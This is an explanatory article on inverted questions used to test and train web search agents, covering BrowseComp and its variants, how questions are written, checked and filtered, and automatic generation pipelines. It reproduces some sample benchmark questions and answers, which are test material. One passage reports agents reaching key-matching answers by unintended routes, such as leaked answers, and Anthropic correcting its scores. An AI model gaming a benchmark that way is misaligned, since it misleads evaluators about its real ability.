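# Inverted questions: building hard-to-find, easy-to-check puzzles to test and train web search agents

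## What an inverted question is and why it is used

An inverted question is written by starting from its answer. The writer picks a fact, usually an obscure name, title or date, and then describes it through several indirect conditions until only that fact fits and no simple search reveals it. Search agents are language models that issue search queries and open web pages over many steps before they answer. AI developers use inverted questions to test these agents and, in far larger numbers, to train them. The best-known set is BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025.

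The writer of an inverted question starts with the answer and chooses each detail to give away little about it. With most questions, such as where a particular painter died, the person asking doesn't know the answer, may not know whether anyone ever recorded it, and uses whatever details they have.

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard page for the benchmark, reproduces three sample questions that OpenAI made public. One of them is about a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience directly, was once helped by selfless ascetics, is known for humour, and had a television show that ran for fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Someone trying to remember a half-forgotten programme might recall some of these details, but probably not that it had fewer than 50 episodes.

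Each condition in such a question is a constraint, or clue. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) express these constraints in set notation. X is the set of everything that could be the answer. A constraint is a test that gives 1 for a candidate that satisfies it and 0 for one that does not. For any group P of constraints, the candidate set, Ans(P), is the set of members of X that pass every test in P. A question is sound if the candidate set for all its constraints contains only the intended answer. Deng and colleagues assume this for their formal analysis, and on the open web it has to remain an assumption because nobody can list X.

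### An invented example

In an invented example with round numbers, an author wants the answer to be one particular painter out of the 10,000 who have some record on the web. The author writes four exact clues.

| Clue | Share of painters who satisfy it | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1863 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Taught at a named academy | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| Exhibited with a named group | 1 in 40 | 250 |
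| Died in a named town | 1 in 200 | 50 |

No single clue is enough to identify the painter. If the four clues are independent, the share of painters who fit all of them is the product of the four individual shares, or 1 in 40 million. Among 10,000 painters, the expected number who would fit by chance is then 0.00025, so the author, who already knows of one painter who fits, can be fairly sure there is no other. But the clues are probably not fully independent. Colleagues at an academy often exhibit together and may well die in the same town, so a careful author would search for other painters who fit instead of relying on this estimate.

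If no web page sorts painters by all four properties, someone trying to answer the question could find a list of the 250 people who exhibited with the group and open their biographies one at a time. In random order, they would open about 125 biographies on average before finding the right one. Checking a proposed name requires verifying only four facts, which may all be in one biography. A grader with the answer key only has to compare two names.

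Inverted questions are used because finding the answer is slow, while checking a short answer against a key is quick and easy to automate. When Deng and colleagues ran a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, on 200 of the training questions they had built, its unsuccessful attempts averaged 169.5 retrieval calls.

Inverted questions are easy to check in the sense that comparing an answer with the key is easy, but establishing that the key is right can be hard. That work falls to whoever writes the question, who may skip it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran into this difficulty in *BrowseComp-Plus* when they tried to attach supporting documents to every BrowseComp question. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the question and the answer and told it to find web pages that supported each clue. For 124 of the 1,266 questions it produced no usable evidence, because it declined to answer or garbled the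 format. The team dropped another 137 because it could not download some of the cited pages. Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005, with instructions to spend at least 20 minutes looking for missing evidence before giving up on a question. They confirmed 830, and the labelling took more than 400 hours.

### Why training needs checkable answers

A search agent works in a loop. The model reads the question, reasons in writing and sends a query to a search engine. It then uses the results to decide whether to open a page, search again or answer. The full record of reasoning, searches and page visits on one question is called a trajectory. To identify the painter, an agent might search for the exhibiting group, find a museum's list of its members, read a dozen biographies, rule out most of the candidates by birth year, and answer with a name.

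In supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, a model learns by imitation. A strong model, the teacher, works through a large number of questions. Developers use the answer key to keep only the trajectories that ended in the right answer, then train another model to predict what the teacher wrote at each step. Without the answer key, that model would also learn to imitate searches that ended in a wrong name. Deng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 as the teacher and trained models of about 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 40,000 successful trajectories.

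Reinforcement learning can work without the teacher. The agent attempts each question several times, a program scores every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Under an answer-only reward, an attempt scores 1 if its final short answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. An agent that guesses the right painter therefore gets the same score as one that finds him by searching.

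Both methods need many marked answers. A developer who lets an agent try each of 10,000 questions eight times has 80,000 answers to mark. Paying experts to read 80,000 research reports is impractical, but a program can compare 80,000 names with an answer key. A second language model usually makes the comparison, since a correct answer may use a different spelling or date format. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this, and Deng and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

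Plain trivia questions also have answer keys and are much cheaper to produce, but a capable model answers them from memory or after one search, so they give it no practice at long searches. They are also a poor fit for reinforcement learning. Common algorithms compare several attempts at the same question, and the model has no difference to learn from if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A useful question therefore has to be hard, but not so hard that every attempt fails. Developers like inverted questions because the author can make the search long and still keep the answer to a word or two. People write the questions for some test sets by hand, while automatic pipelines generate thousands of them for training.

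Published results often use two measures of success for an agent that tries every question k times. Avg@k is the average accuracy over the k attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions the agent answers correctly at least once. The two are equal when k = 1. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each question on any one attempt, independently of the others, its expected avg@4 is 30%, but its expected pass@4 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Pass@4 shows what the agent can sometimes achieve rather than what a user would get, because a user with four conflicting answers and no answer key cannot tell which one is right.

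### From HotpotQA to BrowseComp

Test questions with several steps and a known answer are older than search agents. For HotpotQA (2018), crowdworkers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions that combined them, so they too had the answer in front of them. HotpotQA popularised multi-hop questions, in which a solver needs each finding to make the next search. However, *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a solver had only ten paragraphs to search, and Chen and colleagues say that language models see much of Wikipedia in training. In April 2025, BrowseComp moved the search to the open web, with answers deliberately made hard to find. Other teams soon adapted the format to Chinese (BrowseComp-ZH), Korean, medicine (MedBrowseComp), and text combined with images (MM-BrowseComp). BrowseComp-Plus, by Chen and colleagues, keeps the 830 questions that their students confirmed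 and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every agent searches the same pages.

### Where scores stand

BrowseComp was very hard when it was released. GPT-4o, then a standard OpenAI model, scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for such tasks, reached 51.5%. Seventeen months later, OpenAI reported a score of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra in the launch announcement of the same name. The table compares this with other single-agent results. The attribution of scores to Claude Opus 5 and to Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, comes from the October 2026 edition of Steel.dev's leaderboard.

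| System | BrowseComp score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI, from its own test |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Moonshot AI, from its own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Anthropic, from its own test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI, from its own test |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 84.4% | Deng and colleagues |
| FORT-Searcher, 35 billion parameters | 83.3% | Deng and colleagues, from their own test |

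The top four scores come from developers testing their own models. Deng and colleagues also list 91.2 for Kimi K3, which is exactly Moonshot's number, so they probably copied it. The origin of their DeepSeek figure is less clear.

The order of the top four scores means little, because they lie within 1.1 points of one another and the standard error of a score near 91% on 1,266 questions is about 0.8 points. OpenAI also reports its best result across all effort settings, which biases its figures slightly upwards.

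A larger difficulty is that the scores measure whole systems, of which the model is only one part. Long searches produce more text than a model can handle at once, so developers summarise or discard earlier steps, which they call context management. This adds less than a point to Kimi K3's score, but Steel.dev lists GLM-4.7, an older Chinese model, at 52.0% without it and 67.5% with it. The search engine can matter as much. On the fixed documents of BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues measured 55.9% for GPT-5 with BM25, a classic method that matches words, and 70.1% with a modern neural retriever. Running several agents at once also raises scores. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic reports 88.0% for a single Claude Mythos 5 agent and 93.3% for a group of them.

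These figures also come from models a generation older than the newest ones. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates that launch to 17 November 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

An agent's answer can also match the key even when the agent reached it by an unintended route. Anthropic revised its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection pipeline flagged such answers. For the single agent, the company marked three more solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it flagged 11, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and eight of the answers were still correct. The corrections are much smaller than the gap between 2025 and 2026, so they do not change the overall trend. Anthropic had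 to examine the trajectories to make them, because the final answers had all matched the key.

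## Writing and checking a question by hand

People who write inverted questions by hand follow much the same steps for every benchmark. Once they have an answer and a description of it, they try the question on search engines and language models, have another person attempt it, and look for other answers that fit. An appendix to *LAKEQA* (Wang and colleagues) restates the procedure for BrowseComp. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) describes more fully how its 289 Chinese questions were produced, and *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 300 hand-written Korean questions.

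### Choosing an answer and describing it

For BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues recruited 10 annotators who had master's degrees or doctorates and long experience with web search and language models. Each annotator picked at least five topics from a list of 11, which included film, medicine and law, and listed several people, dates, titles or institutions as possible answers for each topic. An answer had to be a fact that anyone could confirm from a reliable source without interpretation, and it could not be common knowledge.

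The annotator then wrote clues to the answer based on time, place, category or description, usually using at least two of these types. Each question also needed at least one authoritative web page that linked the clues to the answer. BrowseComp's published data doesn't list such pages, so Chen and colleagues had to find the evidence themselves.

Lee and colleagues required at least four steps or four constraints in every question. Of their 300 questions, 160 are multi-hop. The other 140 are parallel questions, whose constraints a solver can search separately and then intersect. They publish an example of each:

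- **Multi-hop:** Question 29 in the Korean-language section of a June 2018 mock university entrance exam discusses a literary work. What is the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that its poet published while alive?
- **Parallel:** A song is the fourth track on an album released in 2025. Its title has five characters, not counting spaces, and the Korean word for "it's okay" occurs seven times in the lyrics. What is it called?

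A question about something that changes over time also had to include a reference date, so that its answer would stay the same. All the evidence had to be text on public web pages, which excluded paid databases, pages behind a login, and PDFs or spreadsheets that a solver would have to download. The answer could not be the title of its own page, because a solver might land on that page without following the intended steps.

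Annotators could not use language models to write or revise questions, but Lee and colleagues encouraged them to test drafts on models with web access. With each question, annotators submitted the expected steps to the answer, the source URLs and the intermediate values so a reviewer could retrace the steps.

Writing such a question is fairly quick. Contributors from outside the research team received 100,000 won for 10 to 15 questions, which Lee and colleagues count as about four hours of work. That is about 16 to 24 minutes per question.

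### A television drama, clue by clue

In one of their sample questions, Zhou and colleagues give three clues about the cast of a well-known Chinese television drama. The second female lead entered the entertainment industry in 1993. The first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, Zhejiang province. The male lead performed at the Spring Festival Gala, state broadcaster CCTV's New Year show, "six years later". The answer is *Love of Parents*.

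The term "well-known" narrows the field a little but has no exact boundary. A solver can use it to decide which dramas to try first, but can't safely exclude a drama just because it seems obscure.

The 1993 clue is easy to check against a proposed drama using a cast list and one biography. Searching from the clue is much harder, because a solver would need a list of actresses by the year they started work, and then every drama in which each of them played the second female role.

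The Huzhou clue is further from the answer. To check it, a solver goes from the drama to its leading actress, then to her husband, then to his home town. Someone who starts from Huzhou has to work backwards through the same links, and a page about the husband may not mention the drama. The clue can also go out of date, because it describes the actress's current husband and a divorce or remarriage could make it false.

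The gala is probably the best place to start, because it takes place once a year and its performers are on record. A solver could list the male actors in one year's programme and look up the dramas in which each had the leading role. To choose the year, the solver could count six years from 1993, the only date in the question, and get 1999. The six years could also start when the drama was first shown, but then the solver would need to know the drama to work out the year. A careful solver would have to try both readings.

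The choice of reading also affects whether the question has only one answer. If the six years run from 1993, every clue describes the actors rather than the drama itself, so any other well-known drama with the same three people in the same positions would also fit. If the six years run from the first broadcast, such a drama would fit only if it came out in the same year as *Love of Parents*.

### Testing whether the question is hard

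Writers first tested their questions with ordinary searches. According to *LAKEQA*, up to five simple searches had to fail to reveal the answer to a BrowseComp question. Zhou and colleagues had their annotators try three keyword combinations on each of Baidu, Bing and Google. If the correct answer appeared on any of the nine pages of results, the annotator revised the question. This check removes the easiest questions, but it covers only the keywords the annotator thought of.

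The next step was to test the question on existing models. Wang and colleagues report that a question was accepted into BrowseComp only if GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent failed to answer it. Zhou and colleagues used a weaker filter. They ran each draft on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search on, and revised it only if both models consistently found the answer easily. The annotator could then make a constraint less explicit or replace telling keywords with vaguer ones.

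That left 480 drafts, which other people then checked.

| Stage of BrowseComp-ZH | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts after the writers' own tests | – | 480 |
| Another annotator finds the answer within 10 minutes | 76 | 404 |
| Another answer also satisfies the constraints | 115 | 289 |

In the ten-minute check, annotators tried to answer one another's questions using search engines but no language models. They found 76 of the 480 answers (16%) in time, even though those questions had all passed the nine searches. People evidently differ a lot in how they search and what they already know.

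BrowseComp used two time limits for different checks. During writing, if another person found the answer within ten minutes, the writer added further conditions. The other limit, two hours, applied to a human baseline, which measures how many of the finished questions people can solve. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *EvoBrowseComp* that they followed BrowseComp in setting up a similar baseline for their own questions. Six people had two hours for each question and could use a browser but no AI assistant. They solved 22% and gave up on the other 78%.

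Lee and colleagues say that people cannot solve BrowseComp's questions within two hours. That is probably too strong, since *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark, required its annotators to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions before starting work.

For the Korean set's human baseline, Lee and colleagues set a shorter time limit, giving native speakers one 30-minute attempt at each of 30 hand-written questions. The speakers could use search engines but not language models, and they solved one question. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. Thirty questions are too few for a precise estimate, and more time might have helped. Even so, the native speakers had slightly more time than it took to write a question, and they nearly always failed.

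### Looking for a second answer

A hard question is still unusable if more than one answer fits it. To look for other answers, Zhou and colleagues ran several of the best available systems on the 404 remaining questions. They name OpenAI's research agent, Perplexity, Doubao, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Annotators then checked by hand whether any answer that differed from the key also met every constraint, and rejected 115 questions (28%). The benchmark lost more questions to ambiguity than to easiness, although the annotators had tried to make every answer unique from the start.

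Lee and colleagues used a similar method. When a model they were testing gave a definite answer that differed from the answer key, they inspected the case by hand. If the model's answer was plausible, they revised or removed the question.

Both methods can show that a question is ambiguous by finding a second answer that fits, but neither can prove that there is only one, because that would mean testing every possible candidate. Failing to find a second answer is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough.

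The risk that a second answer also fits depends on the form of the question. In the Korean poetry example, each step should have only one result: an exam question leads to a work, the work to a poet, the poet to a tenth collection, and the collection to its thirteenth poem. People might still disagree about what counts as a collection, but if they agree on that and the records are right, the answer has to be unique. The answer to the song example may not be unique, and ruling out a rival would require the title and lyrics of the fourth track on every album released in 2025. The television question has the same problem, as does any question that describes its answer through separate properties.

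#### How many ambiguous questions remain

The check on BrowseComp-ZH caught 115 ambiguous questions. If those were a share d of all the ambiguous questions, the check missed 115 × (1 − d)/d, which could have remained in the benchmark.

| Share caught | Ambiguous questions missed | Share of the final 289 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 4% |
| 80% | 29 | 10% |
| 50% | 115 | 40% |

Nobody knows the true value of d, but the systems' scores allow a rough guess. On the final 289 questions, the five systems scored between 22.6% and 42.9%. Suppose that each system was as likely to find a rival answer as the intended one, and that their successes were independent. At least one of the five would then have found a given rival about 83% of the time, which leaves about 23 ambiguous questions, or 8% of the set. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the systems tend to fail on the same questions. Zhou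 and colleagues write that uniqueness "cannot be fully guaranteed", and that answers may change as the web does.

Later work on BrowseComp has found faults of this kind. While preparing *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions because the answer was ambiguous or more than one was valid. One of these asked for the username of the author of a particular story on an internet forum, but the forum credited three usernames. Another question has, strictly speaking, no answer. It asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were two people with the same name.

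Thirteen out of more than a thousand is a small number, but the students were looking for evidence to support a known answer, so they would have noticed a rival answer mostly by accident.

*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a method better suited to finding rival answers. A model first splits the question into smaller ones, each covering a single requirement. An agent attempts the full question several times to produce candidate answers. The model then searches for evidence on every requirement for every candidate, and marks each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. If a candidate other than the key has support on every requirement, it may be a second correct answer. If the key lacks support on any requirement, the question may be faulty.

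Zhao and colleagues developed this mainly to help an agent choose among its own answers, but it also works for auditing questions. They found 10 errors in 200 questions sampled from BrowseComp-Plus, all 200 of which had already passed the students' check. Some of the faulty questions had several fully supported answers, while in others the answer in the key did not meet one of the requirements.

An error rate of 5% in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%. The 5% also excludes any rival answer that the agent never proposed. If 5% of all 1,266 BrowseComp questions were faulty, or about 63 questions, an agent that made no mistakes could still lose up to five points. That is more than half the gap between the best reported scores, around 91%, and a perfect score.

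Some teams have tried to automate the search for rival answers. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang and colleagues had six models answer each question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts gave the same wrong answer, the team took this as a sign that the question had more than one solution and discarded it. The rule needs no human labour, but it discards a question only if at least 15 attempts give the same rival answer, so a question with two valid answers would pass if the models split evenly between them.

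### What happens when writers discard the questions that models solve

If writers discard or rework every question that current models can answer, those models will score badly on the final set. Their low scores when the benchmark launches are then partly a result of how the writers chose the questions.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 draft questions and a 10% chance of solving each of another 500, for an average of 45%. The writers run it once on every draft and discard the ones it solves, which leaves about 100 of the easier drafts and 450 of the harder ones. If the model tries these 550 again, it will solve about 125, or 23%. Its score has fallen by about half, though the model hasn't changed. A second model that also averages 45%, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first one's, would still score about 45% on the remaining questions,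 so it would wrongly appear far better than the first.

According to the summary of BrowseComp in *LAKEQA*, OpenAI's deep research agent had to fail on every question, yet Deep Research scored 51.5% on the finished set. The question writers may have tested an earlier version of the agent. Some of the failures may also have been bad luck on a single attempt, as in the example, or the summary may be stricter than the actual procedure was. Whatever the reason, a model's failure on a question evidently did not mean that the question was beyond it.

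However, filtering doesn't fully explain the low scores on BrowseComp-ZH. The launch results include many models that Zhou and colleagues had not used as filters. Without web access, GPT-4o, which they had used, scored 6.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B, which they had not, scored 5.5% and 6.6%. If the filter were the main reason for the low scores, GPT-4o should have scored clearly below models of similar ability. The filter probably made little difference because it dropped a question only if both GPT-4o and DeepSeek consistently succeeded. The best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, reached only 42.9%, so the questions were hard for nearly every system at the time.

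The effect matters more when the filter is strict. Lee and colleagues also built a machine-written set, keeping only questions that two chosen models had failed. One of those two was also among the models they evaluated, and they rightly report no score for it on this set. People solved 8 of 30 questions from the set, compared with 1 of 30 hand-written ones. Filtering on the failures of particular models seems to select questions that are hard for those models but not necessarily for people.

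It also makes scores on benchmarks of different ages hard to compare. A newer benchmark will tend to look harder simply because its writers had stronger models to test their questions against. GPT-5.5 scored 45.67% on the Korean questions, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, which Lee and colleagues call a substantial drop. Part of the drop may well come from the difficulty of searching the Korean web, but they also limited each agent to 10 search calls per question. And BrowseComp's writers had tested their questions on models from early 2025 at the latest, while the Korean annotators could test theirs on newer ones.

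Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions, because a faulty question looks just like a hard one. If the key is wrong, or if the models keep finding another valid answer, the writer sees only that they failed to match the key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty in this way and that a model solves 60% of the sound ones. Discarding the solved drafts leaves 380 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 12%. If the model solves 90% of the sound drafts, only 95 of them remain and the faulty share rises to about 34%.

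Zhou and colleagues removed the easy questions before looking for rival answers, which is the sensible order. Removing easy questions leaves a larger share of faulty ones, which may partly explain the high rejection rate of 28%. As models improve, writers who insist on questions that the latest model cannot answer will need to check their answer keys more carefully.

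## Generating questions automatically from web pages and graphs

People can write a test set of a few hundred inverted questions by hand, but training needs many thousands. Reinforcement learning also uses questions up, because developers have to replace those the model has learned to answer every time. The Korean annotators took 16 to 24 minutes per question. At that pace, 50,000 questions would take one person 13,000 to 20,000 hours to write, or seven to eleven years of full-time work. Checking would add to that time, and on BrowseComp-ZH it removed 40% of the drafts.

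Automatic pipelines are far cheaper than paying people to write questions. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* that they generated 52,138 questions for $571.80, or about one cent each. The outside contributors to the Korean set received 7,000 to 10,000 won (roughly 5 to 7 US dollars) per question.

### From a seed to a finished question

Most pipelines build an evidence graph, a network of entities and the relations between them, with a source for each relation. They then turn part of the graph into a question. For the invented painter, the steps might look like this:

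1. Choose a seed. The program picks an entity to start from, here the painter.
2. Collect linked facts. It opens pages about him and records that he taught at an academy and exhibited with a group, along with the address of each page.
3. Grow the graph. It does the same for the academy and the group, and finds the academy's first director and the café where the group first exhibited.
4. Sample a part. The graph may have hundreds of entities by now, so the program takes out a small connected piece.
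5. Pick the answer. The painter is one choice, but the café would also do and would give a different question.
6. Draft the question. A language model receives the facts and asks which painter taught at the academy with that director and exhibited with the group from that café. A rewording step then replaces the names with vaguer descriptions.
7. Filter. Other models try the question, and the program discards it if they solve it too easily or can't solve it even with the evidence in front of them.

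A developer who starts from known facts already has an answer key, but the key can be wrong. The model may misread a page in the second step or misstate a relation in the sixth. The answer may also not be unique, because the graph contains only the entities that the program visited. A second painter who fits every clue could be missing from it.

### Sampling pieces of a random graph

In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted questions with no obvious order of steps. Their pipeline starts from a "fuzzy" entity that makes a difficult starting point, taken from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. It browses the web for text about the entity and extracts related entities and relations to form a graph. It then repeatedly picks a random entity in the graph and looks for a new one to connect to it, so the graph can branch anywhere instead of growing as a single chain.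 The pipeline samples pieces of the graph with different shapes, and a language model writes a question and an answer from each.

The number of possible pieces grows much faster than the graph, which Li and colleagues give as a reason the method scales. But questions from one graph share many entities, so a thousand of them are probably less varied than a thousand questions from separate seeds.

One of their published examples shows the kind of connection a random graph can produce. The question asks for a scientific chronology that reconstructs past environmental conditions and ends in the year a late antique author of a Christian hymn died, around the middle of the fifth century. The answer is "Estimated Tree-Ring Chronology: 300-450 A.D." Only the year connects the poet with the tree rings, so knowing a lot about either is little help in finding the other. The answer would be ambiguous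 if another such chronology ended in the same year.

The other published example asks for a musical piece closely associated with a South American capital. The answer given, "the Rue de Rivoli", is a street in Paris and looks like a mistake. Li and colleagues describe filters for trajectories, not for questions. They keep a trajectory only if its final answer matches the answer key, it fits within 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and it contains more than five tool calls. If the key is wrong, hardly any trajectory will match it, so the filters mostly remove the question from the imitation data but don't correct it.

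*WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed both the graph and the sampling. If each new entity connects to only one existing entity, the graph is a tree, with exactly one route between any two entities. *WebSailor-V2* adds links between entities already in the graph, which creates cycles. In the painter example, the program might discover that the academy's first director also founded the exhibiting group. A question can then include a condition that a tree doesn't allow, which is that the director and the founder must be the same person, without naming that person, the academy or the group.

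The denser graph made the old sampling method impractical. The first version sampled at random and tried to list every possible piece with a fixed number of links. A graph with 1,000 links has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten links, and although most of those sets are not connected, far too many remain to list. The second version takes random walks through the graph and keeps pieces with different shapes. It compares shapes with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which repeatedly relabels each entity according to its neighbours' labels and then compares how many entities have each label. The test can fail to distinguish two different shapes, so the second version may discard a few unnecessarily.

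The second version also varies the answer's position within the piece. In a chain of three entities, the two ends are equivalent but the middle is different, so the pipeline writes two kinds of question. Li and colleagues spread their questions evenly over such positions. They also tried training on BrowseComp's test questions, but this worked much worse than training on generated ones, perhaps because the hand-written set is small and noisy.

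Outsiders can't easily check either dataset. Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare search agents in *OpenSeeker*. They list the number of training samples as unknown for both versions and count no samples as openly available, although they say in their introduction that a fraction of the first version's data was released.

### Following paths and links

*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) starts from two existing knowledge graphs: KILT, which draws on Wikipedia, and AMiner, which covers researchers and their publications. The program follows a path of five to nine steps between entities, and the answer is an attribute of the last entity, such as a date. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turns the whole path, including every entity's attributes, into a question with blurred details.

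The program limits the walk to entities with four to eight outgoing links, because an entity with many links is likely to be famous and easy to guess, while one with very few may leave the walk with no next step. A language model then chooses the candidate that best fits the path so far. This makes the questions more coherent, but the walk is no longer random, and the model's choices may make the paths less varied.

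GPT-4o with basic search tries each question four times, and the pipeline discards the question if any attempt succeeds. A question that GPT-4o solves 30% of the time has a 24% chance of passing this filter, compared with 66% for one it solves 10% of the time. A question with a wrong answer key will almost always pass. Lu and colleagues rely on the knowledge graph for correct facts. This is reasonable for the original path, but Gemini can still introduce errors when it rewrites the path as a question.

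Of the 3,250 resulting questions, 1,016 were used for supervised fine-tuning and 2,234 for reinforcement learning. The paper's introduction instead gives a total of 3,090. Lu and colleagues released the data, models and code.

They also made a second set of 2,997 English and 275 Chinese questions with human help. Annotators used OpenAI's o3 to explore websites and draft questions, then had the model try to answer them. The annotators discarded any question that o3 got wrong or for which it found several plausible answers. The automatic pipeline instead discards questions that its test model gets right. The human-assisted set should therefore contain fewer faulty questions, but it can't contain any that o3 was unable to solve at the time. According to Lu and colleagues, both sets were used to train the open models GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6.

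Du and colleagues use the links between ordinary web pages as their graph. They took about 68 gigabytes of English and 9 gigabytes of Chinese web text, picked seed pages at random and followed links from each seed to other pages. A model identifies the main subject of the seed page, which becomes the answer. It then extracts related entities from all the pages and arranges them in a smaller graph, leaving out advertising, menus and other irrelevant text. Answering the question must require several steps through this graph.

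The answer is the main subject of a page, so a solver might land on that page directly. Du and colleagues use vaguer descriptions to prevent this. The Korean annotators could not use page titles as answers for the same reason.

Du and colleagues' pipeline keeps a question only if a strong model fails to answer it from memory but succeeds when given the smaller graph. This produced about 10,300 English and 1,400 Chinese training samples. They released all the samples, including the questions and full trajectories, and the trained model.

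In a comparison of difficulty, the same model averaged 46 tool calls on the generated Chinese questions and 27 on BrowseComp-ZH, while the generated English questions were about as demanding as BrowseComp's. The Chinese questions seem to require longer searches, but faulty questions can also prolong a search.

### Writing the structure before the question

When a language model turns a graph into a question, it may leave out a relation or attach a clue to the wrong entity. To prevent this, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, write each question as a formula before putting it into words. They treat a relation R as a set of pairs. "Born in", for example, contains every pair of a person and that person's year of birth. For a set of entities V, the knowledge projection R(V) is the set of everything that R pairs with a member of V:

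R(V) = {u : there is a v in V such that (u, v) ∈ R or (v, u) ∈ R}

If R is "born in", then the projection R({1863}) contains everyone born in 1863. An intersection of projections requires all of their conditions to hold, while a union requires at least one. Projections can also be nested, so one unknown depends on another. The members of the final set, T, are the answers to the question.

Their example asks which players of a team in the 2004–05 season were born in the 1990s, where the team is an East German football team founded in 1966. With the values from this wording, the formula is:

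T₁ = foundIn({1966}) ∩ isA({East German football team})

T = playIn(T₁) ∩ playAt({2004, 2005}) ∩ bornIn({1990, …, 1999})

T₁ gives the team, Berliner FC Dynamo, and T gives its players who meet the other conditions. The published answer lists several players, so this is not an inverted question with one short answer.

The example also contains errors. The published formula gives the founding year as 1996 instead of 1966 and allows birth years from 1900 to 1999. The wording can't be right either, because nobody born in the 1990s was older than 15 by the end of that season.

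The formula also doesn't connect the team with the season. A player who left Berliner FC Dynamo in 2000 and played for another club in 2004 would satisfy both conditions, because each relation links only two things and "played for this team in this season" links three. The notation could express this by treating each player's spell at a club as a separate entity, but the example doesn't do so.

The notation makes it easier for a model to extend a question without accidentally changing its structure. Since R(S₁) ∪ R(S₂) = R(S₁ ∪ S₂), alternatives such as 2004 and 2005 can be combined into one set. The rest of the formula becomes a list of triplets such as [T, playIn, X] and [X, foundIn, 1966], where T is the unknown player and X is the unknown team.

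An agent then takes a fixed value from the list, searches for information about it and writes a smaller question to replace it. The year 1966, for example, might become the year of some other event that the solver has to identify. The final answer stays the same, but the solver has more to find out. Tao and colleagues replace the fixed values layer by layer to try to avoid leaving an easy clue directly attached to the answer.

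To create starting questions for WebShaper, Tao and colleagues followed random links through Wikipedia and had a model write questions from the articles. They kept about 18,000 questions that an agent solved at least once in five tries. During the expansion, the model QwQ checks that it can't answer each new smaller question directly, and that the value the question replaces is the right type of answer. The second check is weak because the value doesn't strictly have to be the correct answer. A question about a city could pass because its intended answer is a city, even if the clues describe a different one. The process produced 5,000 successful trajectories for training. In a comparison of open datasets, Xia and colleagues list 500 question-answer pairs for WebShaper.

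#### Questions as trees of constraints

Xia and colleagues also use sets in their pipeline, InfoSeek. They write S(c) for the set of candidates that satisfy a single constraint c, so the answer to a parallel question is the only member of S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ). In their example, the constraints are being born in London, graduating from Cambridge and receiving a doctorate from Princeton in 1938, and the answer is Alan Turing. Their multi-hop example goes from the scientist who solved the Enigma code (Turing) to his birthplace (London) and then to the country whose capital it is (England).

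A hierarchical constraint satisfaction problem combines the two. A question x has some direct constraints, c₁ to cₖ, and some sub-questions, y₁ to yₘ, which may have sub-questions of their own. Its answer is:

H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

For example, "Princeton" in the Turing question could become "the university that was called the College of New Jersey until 1896". The solver has to identify the university before using the doctorate clue.

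Taken literally, the formula doesn't work for this example. The answer to the sub-question is a university, so its intersection with a set of people is empty. H(y) has to mean the people who received a doctorate from that university in 1938. The knowledge projections in *WebShaper* have the advantage of making this step from the university to the people explicit.

To build such a question, InfoSeek draws a random entity from Wikipedia to be the final answer and the root of a tree. One agent plans the tree while another reads pages and carries out the plan. They can add several facts that together identify an entity, or deepen the tree by following a link to a new entity. Once the tree is large enough and every entity in it has enough constraints, a language model writes the question.

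Xia and colleagues try to avoid two faults. An underdetermined question has more than one answer. In an overdetermined question, one constraint or a small group of them already gives the answer, so the solver can ignore the rest. To guard against overdetermination, they require that no constraint's candidate set contain another's. This does prevent a single constraint from being enough. If only Turing satisfied one constraint, its candidate set would lie inside the sets for all the others, since he satisfies those too.

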